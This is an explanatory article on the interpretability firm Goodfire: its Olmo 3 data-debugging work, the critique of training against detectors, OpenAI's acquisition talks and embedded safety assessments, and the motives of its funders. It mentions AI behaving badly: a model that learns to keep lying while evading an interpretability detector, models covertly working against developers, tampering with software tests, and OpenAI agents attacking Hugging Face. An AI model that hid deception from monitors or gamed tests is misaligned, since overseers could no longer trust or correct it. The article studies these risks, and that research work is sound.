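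Goodfire still used dictionary learning in a detector of personal data that it built for the retailer Rakuten, one of Ember's first partners. The detector is a probe that reads SAE features instead of raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from probing SAE features, though the method could still suit a particular task.

### Tracing a fault to the training data

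In June, Goodfire described "predictive data debugging", its most fully explained result of the year. It concerns preference training, a late stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjust the model to favour answers like the better one.

A preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to read them all and work out what a model would learn from them. If 300 pairs out of 300,000 reward something the developers don't want, a person who reads 1,000 pairs at random would come across one of them on average, and might easily think it was harmless.

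The researchers studied Olmo 3, a language model from the nonprofit Ai2. Ai2 (2026) publishes the preference pairs, the training recipe and copies of the model from different stages of training, so the researchers could change one part of the training and compare the result with the official model. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or ChatGPT.

Preference training had made Olmo more capable, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. The researchers traced some of this increased willingness to training pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. They then tested changes to the data meant to make Olmo safer while keeping its new abilities. Ai2 gives no figures for how well this worked or how much of the problem those pairs explained.

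The method also predicts, before a full training run, which behaviours the data will strengthen. It identified that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish, which nobody would have thought to test for. This quirk is harmless, but a dangerous one could be just as hard to anticipate.

Researchers had argued that finding unexpected problems was the best use for SAEs. In its account of the Olmo work, Ai2 does not mention SAEs or say which interpretability technique Goodfire used. Another Goodfire study from June, *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, is about the scores a model gives to possible next words, which anyone running the model can read without dictionary learning.

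Goodfire had also released a training tool, Silico, in April. Tools like these could save customers money, since fixing a dataset is much cheaper than retraining a model after a fault appears.

### The dispute over intentional design

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, explained intentional design in an essay published the day the funding was announced. He compared ordinary training to open-loop control, like a heater on a timer that runs for an hour however warm the room gets. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and responding to it. Developers now train a model, test it, change the recipe and train again. McGrath wants them to be able to see what a model is learning during training and correct it then.

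Goodfire had already tried this on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. It used interpretability to guide reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Goodfire reported that the model hallucinated half as often afterwards.

Critics fear that models trained in this way will learn to hide from the tools. Suppose a detector looks for lying by reading the first of two neurons, and training penalises high readings:

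| Model | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Detector reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, before training | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Has stopped lying | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Still lies, but in a way the detector misses | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Both trained models avoid the penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor the honest one, and the developers can't use the detector to tell which one they have. The same worry applies to the hallucination result, unless Goodfire counted hallucinations using something other than the internal signal it trained on.

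One critic argued that Goodfire would make interpretability harder overall, because its business was to measure bad behaviour inside models and then train against the measurement. The critic also defended the slow cycle of training and testing that McGrath hoped to improve on, arguing that developers who don't train on a model's internals have some assurance that training hasn't shaped those internals to look good.

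McGrath accepted much of this. He said he would endorse the technique for something as risky as a leading laboratory's main training run only if researchers found a strong solution to the "train/test issue". Developers could train against some detectors and keep others to check the result, but this works only if a model that evades the first group doesn't automatically evade the second. Developers would also have to avoid repeatedly retraining the model until it passed the final check, since they would then be training against those detectors too.

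The critic agreed that separate detectors might help and that researchers should measure how much. But the critic did not trust Goodfire to do that research, partly because of its commercial focus and partly because it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. McGrath replied that these agreements were no longer part of Goodfire's default paperwork. He also committed the company to not working on self-improving superintelligence.

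The two sides also disagreed about how important intentional design was to Goodfire. McGrath confirmed another commenter's impression that training on interpretability was one of several directions and not crucial to the company's profits. However, Goodfire called intentional design "the first pillar of what we do" in its funding announcement, so investors could reasonably have thought they were paying for it.

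The Olmo work carries less of this risk than the hallucination work, because it changes the training data and does not reward a model for a low reading on a detector. But if developers try many versions of a dataset and keep the one with the best predicted results, they may still choose one for which the tool's predictions happen to be too favorable.

### The talks with OpenAI

In the same discussion, McGrath said that the leading AI companies were unlikely to be Goodfire's main customers. There are very few of them, and each would want exclusive rights, so a contract would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. A customer paying that much would have a strong incentive to develop the technology itself. Goodfire would also struggle to fit its methods into a lab's training system without revealing how they worked. The critic replied that such a company would more likely become a customer first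 and then buy Goodfire.

The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the leaders who had spoken with Goodfire that summer, while OpenAI was investigating its security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* said the talks concerned "a possible acquisition or partnership".

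A price of $5 billion would have been four times the February valuation, turning the Series B investors' $150 million into $600 million on paper in about nine months. Anthropic would have made a small profit from a sale to its main rival. If it put $1 million into the Series A and the Series B reduced its share by 12 percent, its stake would have been worth about $22 million.

Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that neurons are mostly readable without a learned dictionary. OpenAI's interest therefore did not depend on the method Goodfire had started with. It need not have depended on Cammarata being right about superposition either, since a company trying to explain a serious security failure might want a team with several methods.

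The sale did not happen. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reports second-hand in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable another way. He invites readers to draw their own conclusions about the founders' motives. The founders may have wanted Goodfire's tools to be available to more than one laboratory, and may also have expected the company to be worth more than $5 billion later.

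### Four outside groups inside OpenAI

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Each organization would place staff inside OpenAI to examine the company's models or safety work.

Altman had promised more than this in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic made a similar promise. He said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

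The four groups have different jobs and can see different things:

| Group | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor them and correct faults | Model internals, studied with its own platform |
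| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Copies of the model from during the run, its outputs and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Of the four groups, only Goodfire has interpretability as its main task. Transluce became known for describing neurons, but at OpenAI it will mostly study tests and model outputs, including the chains of thought that models write out before they answer.

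#### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. The pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing power and provides equipment and desks. Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest.

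Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce's staff will have access to at least one. The committee will receive the complete report, so OpenAI's overseers could learn of a serious problem in an unreleased model that Transluce couldn't disclose to the public.

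This restriction matters because OpenAI's strongest models are often unreleased, and a model can do harm inside a company before any customer uses it. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

Refusing a fee removes one conflict of interest, but others remain. OpenAI can decide whether the fuller assessment goes ahead, and Transluce gets much of its money from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

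#### Apollo's terms and the objections

Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They want to know whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has occurred in OpenAI's own use of the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

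Under Apollo's publication rules, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

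Under these rules, readers can tell that something is missing but not what it is. The rules also make informal conversations less useful. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised this arrangement in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, but that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

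Apollo had said by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. That would be a poor result for the public, because finding no evidence of sabotage is reassuring only if the investigators could have found it.

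#### Goodfire's terms

Goodfire is more a supplier to OpenAI than an auditor of it. Its interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and use the Goodfire platform to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work progresses.

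Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, but was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. In the passage he quotes, OpenAI describes the role without mentioning a fee. OpenAI also doesn't say there what Goodfire may publish or what OpenAI can remove. Transluce and Apollo both explain this for their own reports.

If Goodfire wants more work from OpenAI, it has a reason to be tactful about OpenAI in public. Their relationship is particularly complicated because OpenAI had recently considered buying Goodfire, and Anthropic owns some of Goodfire's shares. These conflicts matter less for private advice, which OpenAI's researchers can test, than for public assurance, because outsiders will see only what Goodfire publishes.

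The work also gives Goodfire a chance to use its tools on the training of a leading company's models, which its experiments on Olmo could not. It brings the dispute over intentional design closer to a real case. A model could learn to hide from the monitor if OpenAI uses the readings to decide what to reward, or keeps adjusting the training until the warnings stop. Monitoring alone does not teach a model to do this. McGrath had said in February that training a leading model against interpretability tools should wait for a strong solution to the train/test issue, and OpenAI's description of Goodfire's assignment includes alignment as well as monitoring.

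## Did the money follow the evidence or the laboratory's prestige?

Outsiders have to infer funders' motives from when the money arrived, who got it, what the funders wrote about it, and what they did once sparse autoencoders (SAEs) began losing to cheaper tools. Five explanations are worth checking, and they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When money should arrive | Who should get it | After bad results for SAEs |
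|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evidence | Soon after the papers | Whoever can use the method well | Less money, a lower price or a change of method |
| Anthropic's prestige | After Anthropic's endorsement | People and companies close to Anthropic | No change while Anthropic stays keen |
| Founder ties | Whenever the founders ask | People the funder already knew | No change while the founders stay |
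| The AI boom | When AI investment rises generally | Any credible AI company | No change while the boom lasts |
| Demand | After failures that customers can't explain | Companies that might explain them | No change unless customers leave |

The last column should be the most useful, but it is hard to interpret. A single funding round can also combine several of these motives, because its investors may have different reasons.

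### What the investors wrote

Investment firms write announcements after they have decided to invest, partly to help the new company hire, win customers and attract more investors, and partly to improve their own reputation among founders. None of Goodfire's investors mentioned the tests in which other methods had outperformed SAEs. Their announcements are good evidence of which arguments they expected to impress people, but weaker evidence of what persuaded them to invest.

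Deedy Das, who led Menlo Ventures' investment in Goodfire, wrote for the firm in April 2025 that "our thesis was simple": AI models will be everywhere, and people won't be comfortable letting black boxes govern their lives. In February 2026, according to Sourcery's *Inside Anthropic's $100M Anthology Fund w/ Menlo Ventures*, he called Goodfire his biggest current bet but also said that almost no iconic company had come from a venture firm's thesis. Both remarks can be true, but the second suggests that a tidy thesis in an announcement may have had less to do with the decision than it appears.

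With that caution, this is what five investors gave as their reasons:

| Investor | Results | People | Laboratories named | Market | Personal ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed, 2024 | Recent work at "major AI labs" | The founders and Cammarata | DeepMind, OpenAI | Developer tools, regulation | None given |
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Ember, DeepSeek R1, Evo 2 | "The best team" | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Unease about black boxes | A fund it runs with Anthropic |
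| Work-Bench, 2025 and 2026 | SAEs, later the Alzheimer's finding | Founders and researchers | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic (as an investor) | Customers' complaints | Years of knowing Ho |
| B Capital, 2026 | Steering what models learn | None in its own statement | None in its own statement | What one partner saw in an earlier job | None given |
| DFJ Growth, 2026 | The Alzheimer's finding, work in finance | McGrath, Sharkey, Cammarata | DeepMind, OpenAI | A "trust gap" | None given |

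Lightspeed came closest to citing Anthropic's evidence. Its argument for the seed round depended on the claim that unnamed laboratories had learned to map a language model's concepts. It added that engineers could now make "surgical modifications" to a model without retraining it. Anthropic had used the word "surgical" for Golden Gate Claude three months earlier. Deng compared Goodfire's product to brain surgery in the seed announcement, Menlo did the same in 2025, and DFJ Growth wrote in 2026 of fixing failures "surgically". Surgery is an obvious comparison, so this doesn't prove that the investors got it from Anthropic. But they kept using it after Goodfire's own pirate experiment had shown how much else a strong edit can damage.

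Two investors named sparse autoencoders in their announcements, both from April 2025, and neither treated them as Anthropic's achievement. Menlo credited Sharkey with pioneering them. Work-Bench's *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire* (Chesley, 2025) listed them among the advances of the researchers Goodfire had hired. So both investors cited the method as a reason to trust the staff.

By 2026, DFJ Growth was citing Goodfire's own results: the Alzheimer's biomarkers and efficient tuning of models for financial services. In its Series B announcement, Goodfire traced its scientific work to a paper McGrath had co-written, in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to a grandmaster. That work is evidence that people can learn new knowledge from a model, and it did not depend on Anthropic's work.

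The former employers of Goodfire's staff featured prominently in these announcements. DFJ Growth called Goodfire "the center of gravity for interpretability", citing three researchers by name and the team's backgrounds at DeepMind, OpenAI, Stanford, Harvard and Apollo Research. Of the five investor posts and the Series B press release, all six mention DeepMind, five mention OpenAI and two mention Anthropic. If investors were paying for prestige, most of it came from laboratories where Goodfire's staff used to work.

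Work-Bench was the most open about personal ties. Chesley called the investment "truly a case study in community" and, before saying anything about AI, noted that the firm had known Ho for over seven years. In 2026 Work-Bench again put "community & long-term conviction" first and added that one of its team had sketched ideas on a whiteboard with Ho in the earliest days. This explanation is slightly more believable than the usual praise for technology, because Work-Bench could easily have given a scientific reason instead. But a firm that depends on founders coming back to it also has good reason to advertise its loyalty.

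B Capital, the lead investor in the Series B, talked about customers. Yan-David Erlich, a partner there, had been a senior executive at Weights & Biases, whose software tracks machine-learning experiments. He said in the press release, Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), that he had watched thousands of teams who could monitor their models but couldn't tell why the models behaved as they did. Chesley reported hearing the same complaint from businesses. Lightspeed had also expected governments to require explanations. An investor with this view needs someone to solve the problem eventually, but may not care whether the solution involves a learned dictionary.

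### The order of events

The timing of Goodfire's seed round is equally consistent with investors responding to new evidence, a famous laboratory's involvement, or the availability of new money for AI start-ups. Anthropic published its Claude 3 Sonnet results in May 2024, Menlo and Anthropic launched their joint fund in July, and Goodfire announced its $7 million round in August.

Goodfire's Series A seems harder to explain by the evidence. Goodfire announced the $50 million round in April 2025, weeks after Google DeepMind's researchers made SAEs a lower priority. Ten months later, investors valued the company six times higher than before. Going by the dates alone, it might seem that investors either didn't know about the bad results or didn't care.

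That conclusion is premature. Investors agree to deals well before they announce them, so Menlo may have committed before DeepMind's results came out. The news that spring was also mixed, because Anthropic published its circuit-tracing work and the successful hidden-objective audit in March.

Ten months was enough time for the Series B investors to read the papers, so delay can't excuse the investment. The doubts had even reached the business press. In August 2025 Contrary Research told its readers, many of them investors, that researchers disagreed about how effective interpretability was, and that its claims were hard to validate without known correct answers, which favoured alternatives such as linear probes. It also warned that users might lose trust in Goodfire's tools if the feature labels proved misleading.

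But Goodfire was changing its methods in the meantime. Its listed research includes a replication of circuit tracing and a paper on parameter decomposition, both from June 2025. The company claimed credit for pioneering SAEs in its Series A announcement but didn't mention them in its Series B announcement. An investor in February 2026 was therefore funding a company that had already reacted to some of the bad news. An investor betting on evidence could approve of that, but so could one who simply liked the founders.

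The company's $1.25 billion valuation also doesn't show whether investors followed the evidence, because nobody knows what it would have been if the SAE results had been good. Perhaps investors would have valued the company at $2 billion.

### How much a famous laboratory's report is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much weight a funder should give to a laboratory's name. It starts from the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the new evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false:

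new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a funder in 2023 thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that dictionary learning finds concepts a language model really uses. A trusted laboratory then reports success. The funder thinks the chance of such a report was 80 percent if the method works and 20 percent if it doesn't, because even careful researchers sometimes fool themselves. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, or a 50 percent chance.

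| What the funder learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| A trusted laboratory reports success | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Newspapers cover the report | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A second laboratory gets the same result | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

If an unknown team had made the same report, the funder might have put the chance of a false success at 40 percent instead of 20. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, and the probability would rise only to 33 percent instead of 50. The laboratory's reputation accounts for that 17-point difference in this example, and a funder who considers reputation in this way is still relying on evidence.

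The newspapers add no evidence in this example because they would have covered the report whether or not it was right. Real coverage might add a little if a reporter asked independent experts who had examined the work closely. A funder who mistook each article for another experiment and multiplied the odds by 4 each time would go from 50 percent to 94 percent after two articles, without learning anything new about the method. A podcast interview, a public demonstration and an endorsement from the laboratory's chief executive aren't separate experiments either, since they mostly come from one set of results. The second laboratory's ratio is 3 rather than 4 because its researchers used much the same tool and could have had the same blind spots.

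All of this concerns whether the features are real. An investor in Goodfire's first product needed to know whether SAEs would do useful jobs better than cheaper tools, and Anthropic's report is much weaker evidence on that question. Suppose the chance of such a report was 90 percent if SAEs would prove useful and 60 percent if they wouldn't. That ratio of 1.5 raises a 20 percent prior that they would prove useful to only 27 percent. Suppose also that SAEs' losses in the practical tests of early 2025 were three times as likely if SAEs weren't useful. The probability then falls to 11 percent. The same funder could therefore have ended that spring quite confident that Anthropic's features were real, but more doubtful about selling them than before Anthropic published anything.

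Publicity can matter to a rational venture investor even when it carries no information about the science, because early investors partly depend on later ones to pay a higher price, and fame makes that more likely. This reason doesn't apply to grantmakers, who have nothing to resell.

### Paying $1.25 billion for science that will probably fail

The Series B investors put in $150 million for about 12 percent of Goodfire. Ignore dilution, meaning the shrinking of their share when the company issues more, and ignore the wait for their money. Suppose that the company either sells for $5 billion, in which case their stake is worth $600 million, or ends up worthless. They break even if

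p × $600 million = $150 million

so p, the chance of the sale, has to be 25 percent. An investor can expect Goodfire to fail three times in four and still pay this price without losing money on average. To make a decent profit the investor would need somewhat better odds, or the hope of an even bigger sale.

The $5 billion figure isn't absurd. According to The Information, OpenAI considered paying more than that nine months later, although nobody could have known this in February and the sale never happened.

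Even a 25 percent chance of a sale doesn't require a 25 percent chance that the science works, because a laboratory might buy the company for its people. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of a $5 billion sale if Goodfire's science works and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't:

| Chance that the science works | Chance of the sale | Break-even valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | $1.75 billion |
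| 30% | 25% | $1.25 billion |
| 20% | 20% | $1 billion |
| 10% | 15% | $750 million |

An investor who gives the science a 30 percent chance of working can pay what the Series B investors paid. If bad results then cut that chance to 20 percent, the investor should pay a fifth less. Outsiders would still see a billion-dollar valuation, and many would conclude that investors had ignored the results.

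These numbers are invented, and real investors often have a right to be repaid before the founders if the company sells for a low price, which would lower the chance of success they need to justify investing. Still, an investor could have signed whether or not they could judge the science.

### Goodfire, its rivals and the AI boom

Companies devoted entirely to interpretability had raised almost nothing from venture investors before 2024, so percentages would exaggerate the growth in private funding. The sums are small compared with AI investment generally. Thirty notable American start-up rounds totalled $9.5 billion in the week ending 5 December 2026, according to AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026). Goodfire raised $207 million over 18 months, about 2 percent of that one week's total. The smallest deal in AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds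 of July 2026* (2026) was $300 million, twice the size of Goodfire's Series B, and most of the deals listed were in AI.

Both lists are limited to big deals, so they don't show what an ordinary start-up could raise, and they postdate Goodfire's rounds. Nor do they show whether interpretability grew faster or slower than the rest of AI. But they make it hard to argue that the size of Goodfire's funding needs a special explanation.

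Investors have paid far more for a founder's reputation. By early December 2026 Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, had raised $1.2 billion in seed money for Discovery Loop, a new company that aims to speed up science with AI. It had hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. The round came to about $28 million per employee, and its total was almost as much as Goodfire was worth in February. Dean's long record is itself evidence that the new company may succeed. Still, Das, who is not a cautious investor, had said ten months earlier that he couldn't see how anyone justified a billion-dollar seed round.

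Goodfire's closest rivals offer a fairer comparison, since they also sold interpretability but had no famous laboratory among their shareholders. At the seed stage, Tilde raised $8 million and Guide Labs $9.3 million, both more than Goodfire's $7 million, even though Goodfire had a co-founder of DeepMind's interpretability team and money from a fund that carried Anthropic's name. Goodfire then raised $50 million and later $150 million, while the others announced nothing similar.

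By that point, Goodfire differed from its rivals in having direct investment from Anthropic, but also in having a product on sale, results on Evo 2 and DeepSeek R1, and Sharkey on its staff. Guide Labs was attempting something slower, and Tilde moved towards making training more efficient. With so many differences among only three companies, the comparison can't show how much Anthropic's name was worth, but it does suggest that the name wasn't worth much in the seed round.

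### Weighing the explanations for the venture money

The best argument that the money followed the evidence is that Goodfire would have had very little to sell in 2024 without the published results. Lightspeed relied on them, and Ember was largely a commercial version of them. But this argument explains only the first $7 million well. Later investors were responding to evidence from Goodfire itself, and the company had announced some of that evidence, such as the halving of hallucinations, without enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

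The influence of Anthropic's prestige was most visible in the Series A. Das described Anthropic's participation as "a show of conviction", and both Menlo and Goodfire published Amodei's endorsement. Amodei praised interpretability in general but did not mention SAEs or Ember, so his endorsement gave investors no assessment of the product. Menlo also held a stake in Anthropic, so the two firms' support was not independent.

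Prestige explains the Series B less well. The round was three times as large as the Series A, but its press release doesn't mention Anthropic. Venture Capital Access Online presents Goodfire as one of the "neolabs", companies pursuing research that "scaling labs" such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have neglected. Anthropic may have been left out because it owned shares in Goodfire and would have been awkward to list among the scaling labs. But a company whose main asset was Anthropic's approval would surely have found a way to mention it.

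Personal ties clearly helped Goodfire at the start, with Work-Bench and South Park Commons, but they can't account for the lead investors' money. Menlo and DFJ Growth both wrote about a first meeting with Goodfire, and neither gave any sign of an older friendship. Personal ties probably determined who heard the pitch early and led to some of the smaller cheques.

The AI boom explains how much investors put in and how quickly, but not why they chose Goodfire over Tilde. Investors with billions to place in AI will pay more for almost any promising company because good ones are quickly taken.

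Demand is the explanation with the strongest single piece of evidence, OpenAI's interest after the security breaches in the summer of 2026. But that interest came too late to explain any of the $207 million, because Goodfire had announced all three rounds by February. Before then, investors were guessing at future demand. Contrary Research put the market for "explainable AI" at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030, but that category includes many kinds of software unrelated to reading activations, and Ember's published prices implied a very small business. The guess looks better in hindsight than it did at the time. Altman's particular interest in Cammarata, which The Information reported, also suggests that OpenAI wanted certain people and a certain line of research, and might not have approached a start-up without them.

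Goodfire's investors seem to have bet mainly on its people and on a market they expected to emerge. Anthropic's results made the company possible in 2024, and Anthropic's endorsement made the 2025 funding round easier, but neither was essential by 2026.

### The grantmakers

Foundations left a better record of their reasoning than the investors, who published praise after they had invested. The foundations published their terms before they chose recipients. In February 2025, a month before DeepMind's negative results, Open Philanthropy told applicants that the real-world uses of interpretability "have so far been limited" and that researchers had found few cases where it beat methods that treat the model as a black box.

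The funder was equally critical of the alternatives to SAEs. In the research guide that Coefficient Giving now hosts, it wrote that probes had caught models producing falsehoods, answering jailbreaks and tampering with software tests in experiments, but that as far as it knew, nobody had shown that probes were useful for overseeing AI in realistic conditions. It also cited work by Wu and Hilton in which a black-box method estimated the probability of very rare outputs better than one that used activations. A funder swayed mainly by a famous laboratory would probably not have collected so many reasons for doubt.

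The funder offered money because, according to the guide, a partial understanding of models can still reduce risk, and attempting real tasks is a good way to improve the methods. The guide names some cases where steering might work and prompting and retraining might not, such as when a model keeps concealing something after the user has asked about it directly. It also says that many of the goals it lists are probably out of reach of current techniques, and invites research into why. The funder, like the venture investors, was therefore willing to pay for work that would probably fail, but for a different reason. Unlike a venture investor, a grantmaker benefits from a well-explained failure, which helps it decide where to put the next grant.

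Only about half the money in Coefficient Giving's main interpretability grants since October 2023 went to groups that used dictionary learning, so Anthropic's fame did not lead the funder to favour Anthropic's method. The total also did not rise sharply after the papers, as it should have if either the results or the laboratory's name had greatly changed the funder's view. Coefficient Giving had the means to give interpretability much more, since its overall giving grew by more than 50 percent in 2025, according to Berger, and its commitments to technical AI safety roughly doubled.

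Anthropic's researchers may also have influenced funding less directly. Olah had written the interpretability brief for the 2021 call, and the people who judge grants come from a small community. Jake Mendel, for example, came to Coefficient Giving from Apollo Research, which Sharkey co-founded before joining Goodfire. Anthropic's researchers helped decide which subjects such evaluators knew well, and this could have steered money towards interpretability in general long before anyone had a result to check. This kind of influence would not appear as a jump in grants after 2023.

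Timaeus is a useful comparison because its approach, singular learning theory, had no celebrated result from a large laboratory behind it. Four grantmakers on Manifund provided its first $143,000 in August 2023, two months before Anthropic's paper. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received a $160 million grant that Manifund calls Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety. That grant funds the merged organisation's whole programme, so it doesn't show how much the funder valued Timaeus's research. One of the four original backers, Evan Hubinger, worked at Anthropic, which shows how hard it is to find anything in this field that is completely separate from the company. But he was backing a rival line of research, as were the Anthropic employees who gave to Transluce.

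In early 2026, Eric Schmidt bought shares in the interpretability company Goodfire, and his foundation offered interpretability grants on terms that most work on improving SAEs could not meet. Foundation staff may have written those terms without considering his investments, but the contrast is what one would expect from the incentives. The shares could make money if somebody bought Goodfire for its people, while the grants could succeed only if the methods worked or researchers found out why they didn't.
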